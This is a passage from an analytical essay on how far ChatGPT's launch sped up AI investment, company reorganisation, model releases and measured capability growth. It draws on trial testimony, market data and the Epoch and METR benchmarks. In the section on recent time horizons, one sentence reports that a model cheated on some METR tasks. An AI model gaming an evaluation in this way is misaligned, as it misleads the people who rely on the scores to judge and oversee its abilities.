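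The best evidence that the size of the investment predates ChatGPT's launch is Mira Murati's deposition. GeekWire's account of it puts the investment that depended on OpenAI's $100 million revenue target at "as much as $10 billion". It isn't clear whether the $10 billion figure comes from Murati's notes of the time or her later testimony.

Elon Musk's messages are weaker evidence than his testimony suggests that the companies discussed a $10 billion investment before ChatGPT launched. Musk testified that news of the investment had alarmed him and that he had texted Altman about it. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, date the exchange to October 2022. If Musk already knew the amount then, the companies must have discussed it before the launch. But in the text, as quoted in *What’s going on here this is a bait and switch* (2026), Musk objects to OpenAI's $20 billion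 valuation and does not mention $10 billion. SiliconANGLE reported that same month that a 2021 share sale had valued OpenAI at nearly $20 billion, so Musk may have been reacting to the news.

Musk also had a reason to date his loss of faith in OpenAI to this deal, because the company's lawyers argued that he could have objected years earlier. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late.

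A better argument that ChatGPT rescued the deal rests on OpenAI's revenue. Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, reported that it was only about $35 million in 2022. If that figure and Murati's target measure the same thing, OpenAI missed the target by about two thirds and still got the money. The target may never have been a firm condition, or a product with tens of millions of users may have persuaded Microsoft to overlook the shortfall. Microsoft's early access to GPT-4 could also have persuaded it, and the public filings don't show which mattered more.

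### Whether the price or terms changed

In early January, OpenAI was also arranging a sale of existing shares to venture investors at a valuation of about $29 billion. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that this would more than double the company's value. That is true if OpenAI was worth $14 billion in 2021, the figure Laurence (2026) gives in *ChatGPT a 4 ans*. The increase is only about 45% if the company was worth nearly $20 billion, the other reported figure for that year.

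Even that increase might disappear, because Semafor applied the $29 billion figure to Microsoft's investment as well. If the figure included the $10 billion of new money, investors were valuing OpenAI at about $19 billion beforehand, close to the higher 2021 figure, and ChatGPT had hardly changed the price. But investors were apparently willing to pay a similar price in the separate share sale, which would bring OpenAI no new money, so one shouldn't put too much weight on the $19 billion estimate.

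The profit-sharing terms are just as hard to compare. On 10 January, Mathews and Kahn relayed a report that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment and would then hold a 49% stake. When Microsoft announced the deal two weeks later, Fortune (2023) cited a source who said Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until repayment, up to a cap. The terms may have shifted in OpenAI's favour in between, or the sources may have described different parts of a complicated contract. Neither report gives the terms the companies were discussing in October or November, which are needed to measure ChatGPT's effect.

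Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents from early 2023, which came out at the trial, set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in total. GeekWire traces the figure to a January 2023 memo to the board from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. ChatGPT was already popular by then, so the memo doesn't show what Microsoft's executives had expected the previous autumn. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

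Microsoft would probably have made a large investment in early 2023 without ChatGPT. It had seen GPT-4, reached advanced talks by October, and kept negotiating through a bad year for technology shares. It is less certain that Microsoft would have committed the full $10 billion. Bass's sources said that Microsoft would pay over several years, and Mathews and Kahn could not establish how the sum was split between cash and computing services. A more cautious Microsoft could have agreed to the same headline figure but paid it more slowly, or made later payments depend on revenue.

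Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI added less than that amount to the resources going into AI, because some of the computing power came from Microsoft's own AI teams. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from those teams.

ChatGPT probably influenced OpenAI's later fundraising much more. Altman testified that 2023 was "the beginning of the inflection", when the company realised it would need far more computing power for research and for serving the public. He said OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in total. Microsoft's $13 billion is around 7% of that, and almost all of the rest came after ChatGPT had given OpenAI a large consumer business.

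### Start-up funding in a falling market

Venture investors were interested in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, before ChatGPT launched. Image generators interested them most. Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, announced on 17 October 2022 that it had raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. Jasper, the writing-tool company, announced the next day that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

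Both companies announced these deals near the bottom of a severe market downturn. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at its lowest point of the year on 12 October. Laurence writes that the index fell as much as 25% from its peak as inflation and interest rates rose, and that shares in Nvidia, Meta and the software company Palantir were down around 70% at their lowest. Investors were therefore willing to back generative AI while they were avoiding much of the technology industry.

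Stability AI and Jasper raised money before ChatGPT launched, which makes it harder to argue that generative AI would have run out of money in 2023 without it. But together they raised less than 1% of what investors put into generative AI companies in 2023. Investors who will put $100 million into a promising start-up may not put in several billion to train its next model, and they may lose interest if its product doesn't catch on.

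Stanford University's 2024 AI Index puts private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 level. Yet private investment in AI as a whole fell from about $103 billion in 2022 to $96 billion in 2023, after falling by about a quarter in 2022. The 2023 boom was therefore confined to generative AI, and private investment in the rest of the field dropped by nearly $30 billion.

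Those figures may mean that investors moved money from self-driving cars, medical software and other kinds of AI into chatbots, in which case ChatGPT changed what they funded more than how much they invested. Or the downturn may have been reducing all start-up funding, and generative AI attracted money that would otherwise have left the field. Even a shift of money within AI would have sped up work on language models, because their developers received it. If the 2023 figure counts Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in full, about 40% of that year's generative AI investment came from a deal the two companies were negotiating before the launch.

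In the 2025 edition, generative AI investment rose by 19% to $33.9 billion in 2024, while all private AI investment rose by about 45%. Total private investment thus began to grow again more than a year after the launch. Laurence cites the 2026 edition for corporate investment in AI, which rose from $252 billion in 2024 to nearly $582 billion in 2025. This measure also includes mergers and acquisitions, so it does not continue the private investment series.

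### Chips and data centres

Private investment figures leave out what the largest companies spend on themselves. That spending appears in their capital expenditure on buildings and equipment, and in the sales of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run large models.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from about $2.0 billion in the quarter to April 2021 to $3.8 billion in the quarter to October 2022, but by then it had almost stopped growing. In the next quarter, which included ChatGPT's first two months, it fell to $3.6 billion. It recovered to $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023, then jumped to $10.3 billion in the quarter to July. It reached $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024, about five times the level a year earlier.

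The sharp turn came between five and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. That delay is about what one would expect if the launch caused the turn, because customers have to approve budgets and place orders, and Nvidia has to get the chips made. The timing would also fit a reaction to GPT-4, if customers ordered quickly, or a reaction to both.

Capital expenditure picked up later. The table shows what the four largest spenders paid for property and equipment, in billions of dollars, according to their annual accounts. The figures are rounded, so the columns do not always add up exactly.

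| Company | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61 | 64 | 53 | 83 |
| Alphabet | 25 | 31 | 32 | 53 |
| Meta | 19 | 31 | 27 | 37 |
| Microsoft (years to June) | 21 | 24 | 28 | 44 |
| Total | 125 | 150 | 140 | 217 |

The total rose by 20% in 2022, fell by 7% in 2023 and then rose by 55% in 2024. Amazon accounts for the fall, and much of its spending goes on warehouses, which it had expanded rapidly during the pandemic. But the other three companies' combined spending was also flat, at about $87 billion in both 2022 and 2023. So for a year after ChatGPT came out, these companies mainly shifted their spending toward AI chips, as Nvidia's revenue shows, without spending much more overall.

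Meta's plans show how little one can infer from the launch date alone. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, Meta told investors to expect capital expenditure of $34–39 billion in 2023, and said that AI capacity accounted for almost all of the increase. It wanted much of that capacity for recommending posts and choosing advertisements. In February 2023, two months after the launch, it cut the forecast to $30–33 billion, partly because it had found a cheaper way to build data centres.

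Shareholders had reacted badly to Meta's October plan, and the company could plausibly have made deeper cuts in 2023 if no AI product had become a hit. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were also looking for savings. ChatGPT's most important effect on investment in its first year may have been to give executives a reason to protect AI spending while they cut other things. This effect would be almost invisible in the table, because a budget that would otherwise have fallen would have stayed level.

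The increase in investment by 2024 is much too large for protected budgets to explain. Some of it must come from demand for chatbots and the models behind them, and ChatGPT created a good deal of that demand. Another chatbot might have created the same demand by then, so ChatGPT's effect on investment depends on how replaceable it was.

### Why comparing before and after is not enough

The difference between spending before and after ChatGPT's launch is an unreliable estimate of the launch's effect, because the launch happened once, affected the whole industry and was followed by other large changes.

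OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, between ChatGPT's launch and the jump in Nvidia's revenue. GPT-4 existed before ChatGPT came out and would probably have reached the public that spring anyway. Customers who ordered chips because of GPT-4's capabilities would therefore probably have ordered them without ChatGPT, but those who ordered because a hundred million people were using ChatGPT would not have. A company that ordered chips in April 2023 had seen both GPT-4 and ChatGPT's popularity, and may not have known which one persuaded it.

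Nvidia had also begun to ship a much faster chip, the H100, in autumn 2022. Some customers would have bought it whatever OpenAI did.

Interest rates also complicate the before-and-after comparison. The US Federal Reserve began raising its main rate from close to zero in March 2022 and brought it above 5% in 2023. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and distant profits less valuable, so they should have reduced investment in AI and made ChatGPT's effect look smaller than it was. But technology shares recovered strongly in 2023, partly because investors expected rates to stop rising, and the recovery made it easier for companies to raise money. Excitement about AI also contributed to the recovery, so one cannot simply subtract the recovery's effect on investment.

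Comparing companies that worked on generative AI with companies that did not would remove some of the effect of interest rates, but not the effect of GPT-4, which affected the same companies as ChatGPT. It would also count twice any money that investors moved from the second group to the first, once as a gain for generative AI and again as a loss for the other companies.

### What share prices add

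Economists have tried to get round these problems with event studies, in which they examine share prices around an announcement over a period short enough that little else should have changed. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) covers several of these studies, including *Generative AI and Firm Values* by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023).

Eisfeldt and her colleagues estimated how much of the work in each occupation generative AI could do or help with. They combined these estimates with data on employees' occupations to give every listed American company an exposure score. They then compared the most exposed companies with the least exposed. An investor who bought shares in the first group and bet against shares in the second would have gained about 0.4% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, or roughly 4% over ten trading days.

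That is a large difference for two weeks, and it suggests that investors learned something from the launch long before most companies had changed their budgets. But part of the difference may be due to interest rates. On the day ChatGPT came out, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that rates might soon rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. Comparing two groups of companies removes whatever moved all shares equally, but companies whose staff mostly write, analyse and program are often technology companies, which tend to gain more than others when investors expect lower rates. Researchers have to adjust for this before they can attribute the whole difference to ChatGPT.

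Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is a useful check because it came at a different time from the launch and took access away. The review describes research which found that more exposed Italian companies did worse during the ban than less exposed ones. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the gains after the launch had come only from interest rates. By the time of the ban, though, ChatGPT also gave subscribers access to GPT-4, so the ban is better evidence of the value of having such a tool than of the effect of launching the first version.

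Other studies in the review found weaker effects. Pietrzak (2023) found little market response when companies mentioned ChatGPT in their regulatory filings, and Bughin (2023) found significant returns only for companies that had invested substantially in AI. Investors apparently did not reward every company that mentioned ChatGPT, so it is a little more likely that the gains reflected their judgement about which companies would benefit.

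Later releases also moved share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each release, it ranks American companies by how closely their shares had followed AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Companies whose shares had followed AI use most closely outperformed the others around the releases. The data begin in January 2024, when investors already knew to watch for such announcements, so the paper can't show how they would have reacted to a first chatbot from another company. It does suggest that investors can respond to releases from companies other than OpenAI, and to releases that aren't consumer products.

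All of these studies measure share prices, which are only indirectly related to investment. A company whose staff could use ChatGPT might become more valuable without spending anything on AI research. Higher share prices can help companies raise money, but Microsoft and Alphabet already had plenty, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded.

Even a better event study would not show how much difference ChatGPT's launch made. Share prices respond to news, and the news in December 2022 was that language models had become good enough for a great many people to want them. If investors would otherwise have learned this from Bing in February 2023 or GPT-4 in March, the exposed companies would have made much the same gains a few months later, and ChatGPT only brought those gains forward. If no other company would have released a popular chatbot for two years, ChatGPT contributed far more.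 Investors in December 2022 could have bid up the shares by the same amount in either case.

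## Hiring, reorganisation and release dates after the launch

Companies reassigned staff sooner than they raised budgets. Alphabet's capital expenditure hardly changed in 2023, but within weeks of ChatGPT's launch Google had assigned engineers to a competing chatbot, and within five months it had merged its two main AI laboratories. Some of these decisions are easy to tie to the launch because the managers who made them cited ChatGPT. The link is weaker for many of the models released in 2023, because their developers had started work on them before the launch.

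### The "code red" at Google

According to City AM, The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that Pichai had moved several teams to speed up AI development. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their executive jobs in 2019, attended several meetings about the company's AI products that month. They pitched ideas for adding chatbot features to search, according to the newspaper's account cited in The Decoder's *Google plans chatbot search engine and 20 new AI products*. In January, according to Forbes, Brin asked for access to LaMDA's code, apparently his first such request in years.

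Pichai said on a New York Times podcast in March 2023, "I did not issue a code red", though he accepted that other people at Google had probably used the phrase in emails, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*. The disagreement over who used the phrase matters little for the counterfactual, because Pichai also confirmed that he was pushing teams to move urgently.

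Google's instructions to its engineers are better evidence than the phrase. Engadget's *Google's experimental ChatGPT rivals include a search bot* cites a CNBC report that managers told the LaMDA team to prioritise a ChatGPT competitor over every other project and to skip unrelated meetings. The team's test version, Apprentice Bard, looked and worked much like ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, every major Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months. These accounts come from unnamed employees, but they are consistent with what Google did next.

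Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Microsoft had moved its event forward to counter Bard, so by then each company was reacting to the other as well as to ChatGPT. This makes it hard to say how much of the hurry came from ChatGPT's launch alone.

### Faster reviews and the merger with DeepMind

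Google also changed how it reviewed new products. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation that said Google would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI. It also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the fairness and ethics review of products. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that workers told Bloomberg in April that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up. Bloomberg also reported that the head of AI governance had overruled her own team's finding that Bard was not ready. She responded that a group of senior leaders had decided on a limited, experimental launch.

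Pichai gave a different impression that June. He told Bloomberg that Google was taking its time because people ask it questions such as how much Tylenol to give a three-year-old. "There's no room to get that wrong", he said (Pastis, 2023, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*). Google had just delayed Bard's European launch because privacy regulators objected, so the delay is little evidence of the company's own caution.

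Both accounts are probably right, but about different products. Bard was still an experiment on its own website, and Google had lowered its standards for that site more than for its search page. Google let volunteers try AI-written answers in search from May 2023, but did not show them to American users in general until a year later. ChatGPT seems to have ended Google's reluctance to offer a chatbot, but Google kept much of its caution about search.

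On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team in its research division. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind and took charge of the combined laboratory, told staff they needed "to work with greater speed" and to simplify how they made decisions. In his memo, which Google DeepMind (2023) published, he did not mention ChatGPT, but he said the leaders of the two groups had been coordinating their work "over recent months". Alba and Love note that Alphabet had announced in February that it would stop counting DeepMind among its speculative businesses and include it in corporate costs. The integration had therefore begun within about two months of ChatGPT's launch.

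The timing of the merger is hard to explain without ChatGPT, because Google had kept the laboratories apart since buying DeepMind in 2014, despite Jeff Dean's earlier call to pool computing power. Google might still have merged them eventually. Two teams training large models separately need more chips than one, and The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2021 Google had turned down DeepMind's request for more independence.

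The merger affected which models Google built as well as which it released. Dean gave up managing large teams and became chief scientist, and his first major project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, The Next Web reported. By July 2023, Brin was in the office three or four days a week working with the researchers on the first of these models, Gemini, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google released Gemini that December.

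### Meta's new group and an older model

Meta had no big plans for a consumer chatbot before the generative AI boom, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was concentrating on virtual reality, and the company had laid off 11,000 people weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Fortune (2023) reported. On 27 February 2023 he announced a product group for generative AI, to work first on chat in WhatsApp and Messenger and later on AI "personas". According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), Meta had been more cautious than Microsoft and Google about putting such technology into products.

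Zuckerberg did not credit ChatGPT in the announcement, but its launch probably prompted Meta to form the group, since the company had no such plans three months earlier. The group started small, with dozens of employees from teams across the company, according to TechCentral. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led it, told Goldman that his job was to develop leading models and "put them in product at record speed".

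By contrast, LLaMA, which Meta had released three days before the announcement, was already in development when ChatGPT launched. Goldman writes that Meta's researchers spent the winter working on it after the Galactica episode. The researchers estimate in their paper that they used 2,048 Nvidia chips for about five months to develop the models. Since Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023, that work would have begun by about late September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Meta's documentation dates the final training of the released versions to between December and February, after the launch.

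ChatGPT's effect on Llama 2, which Meta released on 18 July 2023, is less clear. Meta says it began training the model in January, after ChatGPT had become popular but before Zuckerberg formed the product group. It might have trained a successor to LLaMA anyway. Meta let businesses use Llama 2 for free because the first model had leaked online and the company's leaders were surprised by how many people wanted it. LLaMA would probably have come out without ChatGPT, but fewer developers might have been interested in it.

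### OpenAI's staff and the wider job market

OpenAI had about 300 employees when ChatGPT launched and planned to cap new hiring at 250 to 300 people. By November 2023 it had about 770 employees. That growth required at least roughly 470 hires, about 170 more than the top of the planned range.

If the cap shows what OpenAI would have done without ChatGPT's success, the launch added roughly 170 to 220 people in a year, or more if the cap already allowed for some of that success. But OpenAI was growing in other ways before anyone knew that ChatGPT would be popular. Semafor reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 contractors over the previous six months, some to label data and others to write examples of programming. Many of the later employees presumably ran and sold a product with a hundred million users, work that does not directly produce a better model.

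Across the economy, demand for AI workers did not rise in the year after the launch. The 2024 AI Index, using data from the job-market firm Lightcast, finds that the share of American job postings asking for AI skills fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. It attributes the fall partly to fewer postings from companies that usually hire many AI workers. The share rose to 1.8% in 2024, according to the 2025 edition, and postings that mentioned generative AI rose from about 16,000 in 2023 to about 66,000 in 2024.

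Technology jobs in general were hard to find in this period. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks job cuts, counted about 165,000 at technology companies in 2022 and more than 260,000 in 2023. Postings for software developers on Indeed fell by more than half between early 2022 and the end of 2023, and the decline began long before ChatGPT launched. Reuters (2023) described AI as a bright spot for investment in an industry that was cutting thousands of jobs.

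AI hiring may have held up better than it would have without ChatGPT, but the national figures can't establish this. They include anyone whose job involves AI, such as people who build fraud detectors or film recommendation systems, so the few thousand people who could train a leading language model hardly affect the totals. Google and Meta also met their first staffing needs by reassigning existing employees, which doesn't produce job advertisements.

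### Researchers moving into language models

Publications are a better way to follow researchers than job advertisements. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva and colleagues analysed 16,979 preprints about language models, comparing those from 2023 with those from 2018 to 2022. They used authors' earlier papers to identify their previous fields. Half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from parts of computer science other than language processing. The number of language model papers in the computing and society category grew twentyfold.

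That is a large movement, but not all of it sped up AI development. A paper on how students use ChatGPT counts as research on language models but doesn't improve them. Interest had also been growing for years, and some newcomers must have begun their projects before the launch. Separating ChatGPT's effect from that trend would require data on when researchers started their projects instead of when they published them.

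The same study found that companies' share of the papers fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big technology companies published less. This fits the report that Google became more secretive after ChatGPT. Publication data therefore miss some of the most relevant researchers, because a person who moves to a secret project may stop publishing.

Some moves led to new competitors. Two of the researchers behind LLaMA left Meta in 2023 and founded Mistral in Paris with a former DeepMind researcher. That June, when the company was a few weeks old, it raised €105 million. The founders had the necessary skills before ChatGPT, but they would have found it much harder to raise that much so early without the excitement about chatbots.

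### Which releases ChatGPT changed

The table lists major chatbots and models released between August 2022 and December 2023, with a judgement about how ChatGPT affected each. "Brought forward" means the company already had the product or was building it, and released it sooner. "Begun in response" refers to the product, which may use an older model. Inflection, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman helped start in 2022, made the chatbot Pi, and Elon Musk's xAI made Grok.

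| Date | Release | Effect of ChatGPT | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Planned before | Came out before ChatGPT |
| September 2022 | Character.AI | Planned before | Came out before ChatGPT |
| Mid-November 2022 | Galactica (Meta) | Planned before | Came out before ChatGPT |
| Late November 2022 | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Planned before | Came out days before ChatGPT |
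| 7 February 2023 | New Bing (Microsoft) | Brought forward | Already in development; sources say Microsoft moved the event up to counter Bard |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | Planned before | About five months of development |
| 27 February 2023 | Snapchat's My AI | Unknown | Used OpenAI's technology; Snap's earlier plans are not public |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Planned before | Pre-trained by August 2022, with release planned for early 2023 |
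| 14 March 2023 | Claude (Anthropic) | Probably brought forward | Anthropic was waiting for another company to go first, but had also lost FTX's support |
| 16 March 2023 | Ernie Bot (Baidu) | Probably begun in response | Reports of the plan appeared in January 2023; Baidu already had language models |
| 21 March 2023 | Bard (Google) | Begun in response | Managers told the LaMDA team to make a competitor to ChatGPT |
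| 2 May 2023 | Pi (Inflection) | Planned before | Inflection raised $225 million in 2022 to work on conversational AI |
| 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2 (Google) | Unknown | Successor to a model from April 2022 |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Unknown | A successor was likely anyway, but Anthropic had new money and competitors |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Unknown | Training began in January 2023 |
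| 27 September 2023 | Meta AI assistant | Begun in response | Meta had no big chatbot plans before the boom |
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Probably begun in response | Company founded in spring 2023 |
| November 2023 | Grok (xAI) | Probably begun in response | Company founded in March 2023 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | Unknown | ChatGPT's users made a cheaper model more valuable, but OpenAI also had other customers |
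| 6 December 2023 | Gemini (Google) | Probably begun in response | First major project of the merged laboratories |

Of the 16 releases after ChatGPT, three were already planned, two were probably or certainly brought forward, six were probably or certainly begun in response, and the cause of the other five is unknown. These counts depend on what one includes and should not be treated as a measurement. Pi is the most interesting of the three planned releases, because Inflection was founded to make a conversational assistant and had the money to do it. Pi could have become the first popular chatbot of 2023, although no public evidence shows when it would have launched without ChatGPT.

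Almost everything released by the end of March 2023 relied on a model that existed, or was in development, before ChatGPT launched. The clearest example is Bard, which Google built in response to ChatGPT but based on a small version of LaMDA. Pichai compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars, The Decoder reported, and said that Google had more capable models. One of these was PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that Google had presented in April 2022.

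Releasing Bard in March therefore gave the public earlier access to existing technology without creating anything better. The release could still have helped Google improve its later models by supplying feedback and keeping executives interested. But anyone who judges progress by the number of new chatbots in spring 2023 will greatly overestimate how much AI capabilities had advanced since November 2022.

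Most models that companies started after the launch came out from September 2023 onwards. Gemini is the one that ChatGPT most likely sped up, because Google pooled its researchers and chips to train it. But if DeepMind and Brain had stayed separate, each would still have trained new models in 2023, and those might have been nearly as good. Mistral and xAI might not have existed without ChatGPT, but their first models did not surpass GPT-4, so they added competitors without advancing the best available AI.

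Competition may also have kept Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, from the public. In January 2023 Hassabis told Time that DeepMind was considering a private test of Sparrow that year. DeepMind never opened a test to the public, and after the merger its researchers worked on Google's shared models. Without ChatGPT, some people might have tried Sparrow before anything resembling Bard.

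## Whether model capabilities grew faster afterwards

If the launch sped up capabilities as well as releases, the best models should have started improving faster at some point afterwards, and a graph of their scores should bend upwards. The date and size of the bend, and the amount of computing used to develop the models, can make some explanations more likely than others, but a bend alone would not show that the launch caused it.

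### Two measures of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Models usually go from failing most of a benchmark to passing nearly all of it within one to three years, after which the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it describes in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

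The method gives each model an ability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If C equals D, the model should score about half. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once, which puts two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

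Equal steps on such a scale may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability*, an essay on this problem, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. So a claim that progress has doubled depends partly on how Epoch built the scale.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no good record. Models then attempt each task several times. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons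 of Frontier AI Models* explains that such a model cannot necessarily do two hours of a person's job, because the test tasks are unusually self-contained and a computer can check the results.

### A flat year after the launch

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8 on the index, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The first model to beat it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, with 126.6. Epoch AI has since used data from September 2026 to re-estimate the scores at 126.2 and 126.5, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. So 15 months after ChatGPT launched, the best model available to the public was hardly better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had pre-trained before that launch.

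METR's results for the same period are just as flat. On its current tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and a November 2023 version has one of 3.6 minutes.

More companies did catch up with OpenAI, though. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, and that a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. But in Epoch's data, every model to take the lead since GPT-4 has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, all of which were training large models before ChatGPT. If companies founded after the launch, such as xAI and Mistral, have made the best models improve faster, they did so by putting pressure on those three.

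### The faster growth from 2024

To test whether the rate of progress changed, Epoch took the top score at each point between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at the date giving the best fit, which was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 85% faster, which Epoch rounds to 90%.

There is fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but its date is uncertain. A trend made of two lines outperformed a single line in about 80–90% of Epoch AI's resampled datasets, depending on how heavily Epoch penalised the extra complexity. Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also warns that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint suggests.

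METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, so at that point there was little sign of a change of pace after ChatGPT. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and doubled the number of long ones. The table gives the doubling times from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), where a shorter time means faster progress.

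| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress since 2024 looks about twice as fast as the average for the whole series. But changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so how large the speed-up appears depends a good deal on which tasks METR uses. METR also did not retest the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the figure of 197 days relies on old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

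METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the curves too shallow and exaggerated the strongest models' horizons. The March 2026 correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The correction hardly affected the trend since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

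These measurements are too noisy to date a change to within a few months. A critique on LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Another, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that several quite different growth curves fit the data. METR (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, agrees that many people overstate the precision of the results.

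The latest values are the least reliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of about 17 hours, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June 2026. Its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

### Training compute

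If money raised after the launch had sped up AI by paying for larger training runs, the computing used to train the best models should have started to grow faster. Epoch estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, an increase of about 4.5 times a year between their releases. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, an increase of about 3.9 times a year from GPT-4. Both rates are close to the four to five times a year that Epoch has reported for leading models since 2010.

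There is no clear sign that the growth rate changed around 2022. But the estimates are rough, and the comparison depends heavily on GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has never disclosed. If GPT-4's compute was at the bottom of Epoch's 90% interval, the growth rate would have risen from about 3.2 to 5.9 times a year, and if it was at the top, the rate would have fallen from about 5.9 to 2.9 times a year.

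Later models also fit the old trend reasonably well. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, guesses that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train it and says this roughly matches the longer trend.

The next table shows how loosely compute and scores have been related since GPT-4.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
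| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 with only about three times the training compute, so larger training runs explain little of the rise after the bend. Better methods and data must have contributed a great deal, along with any compute that companies used for experiments, which these figures don't include.

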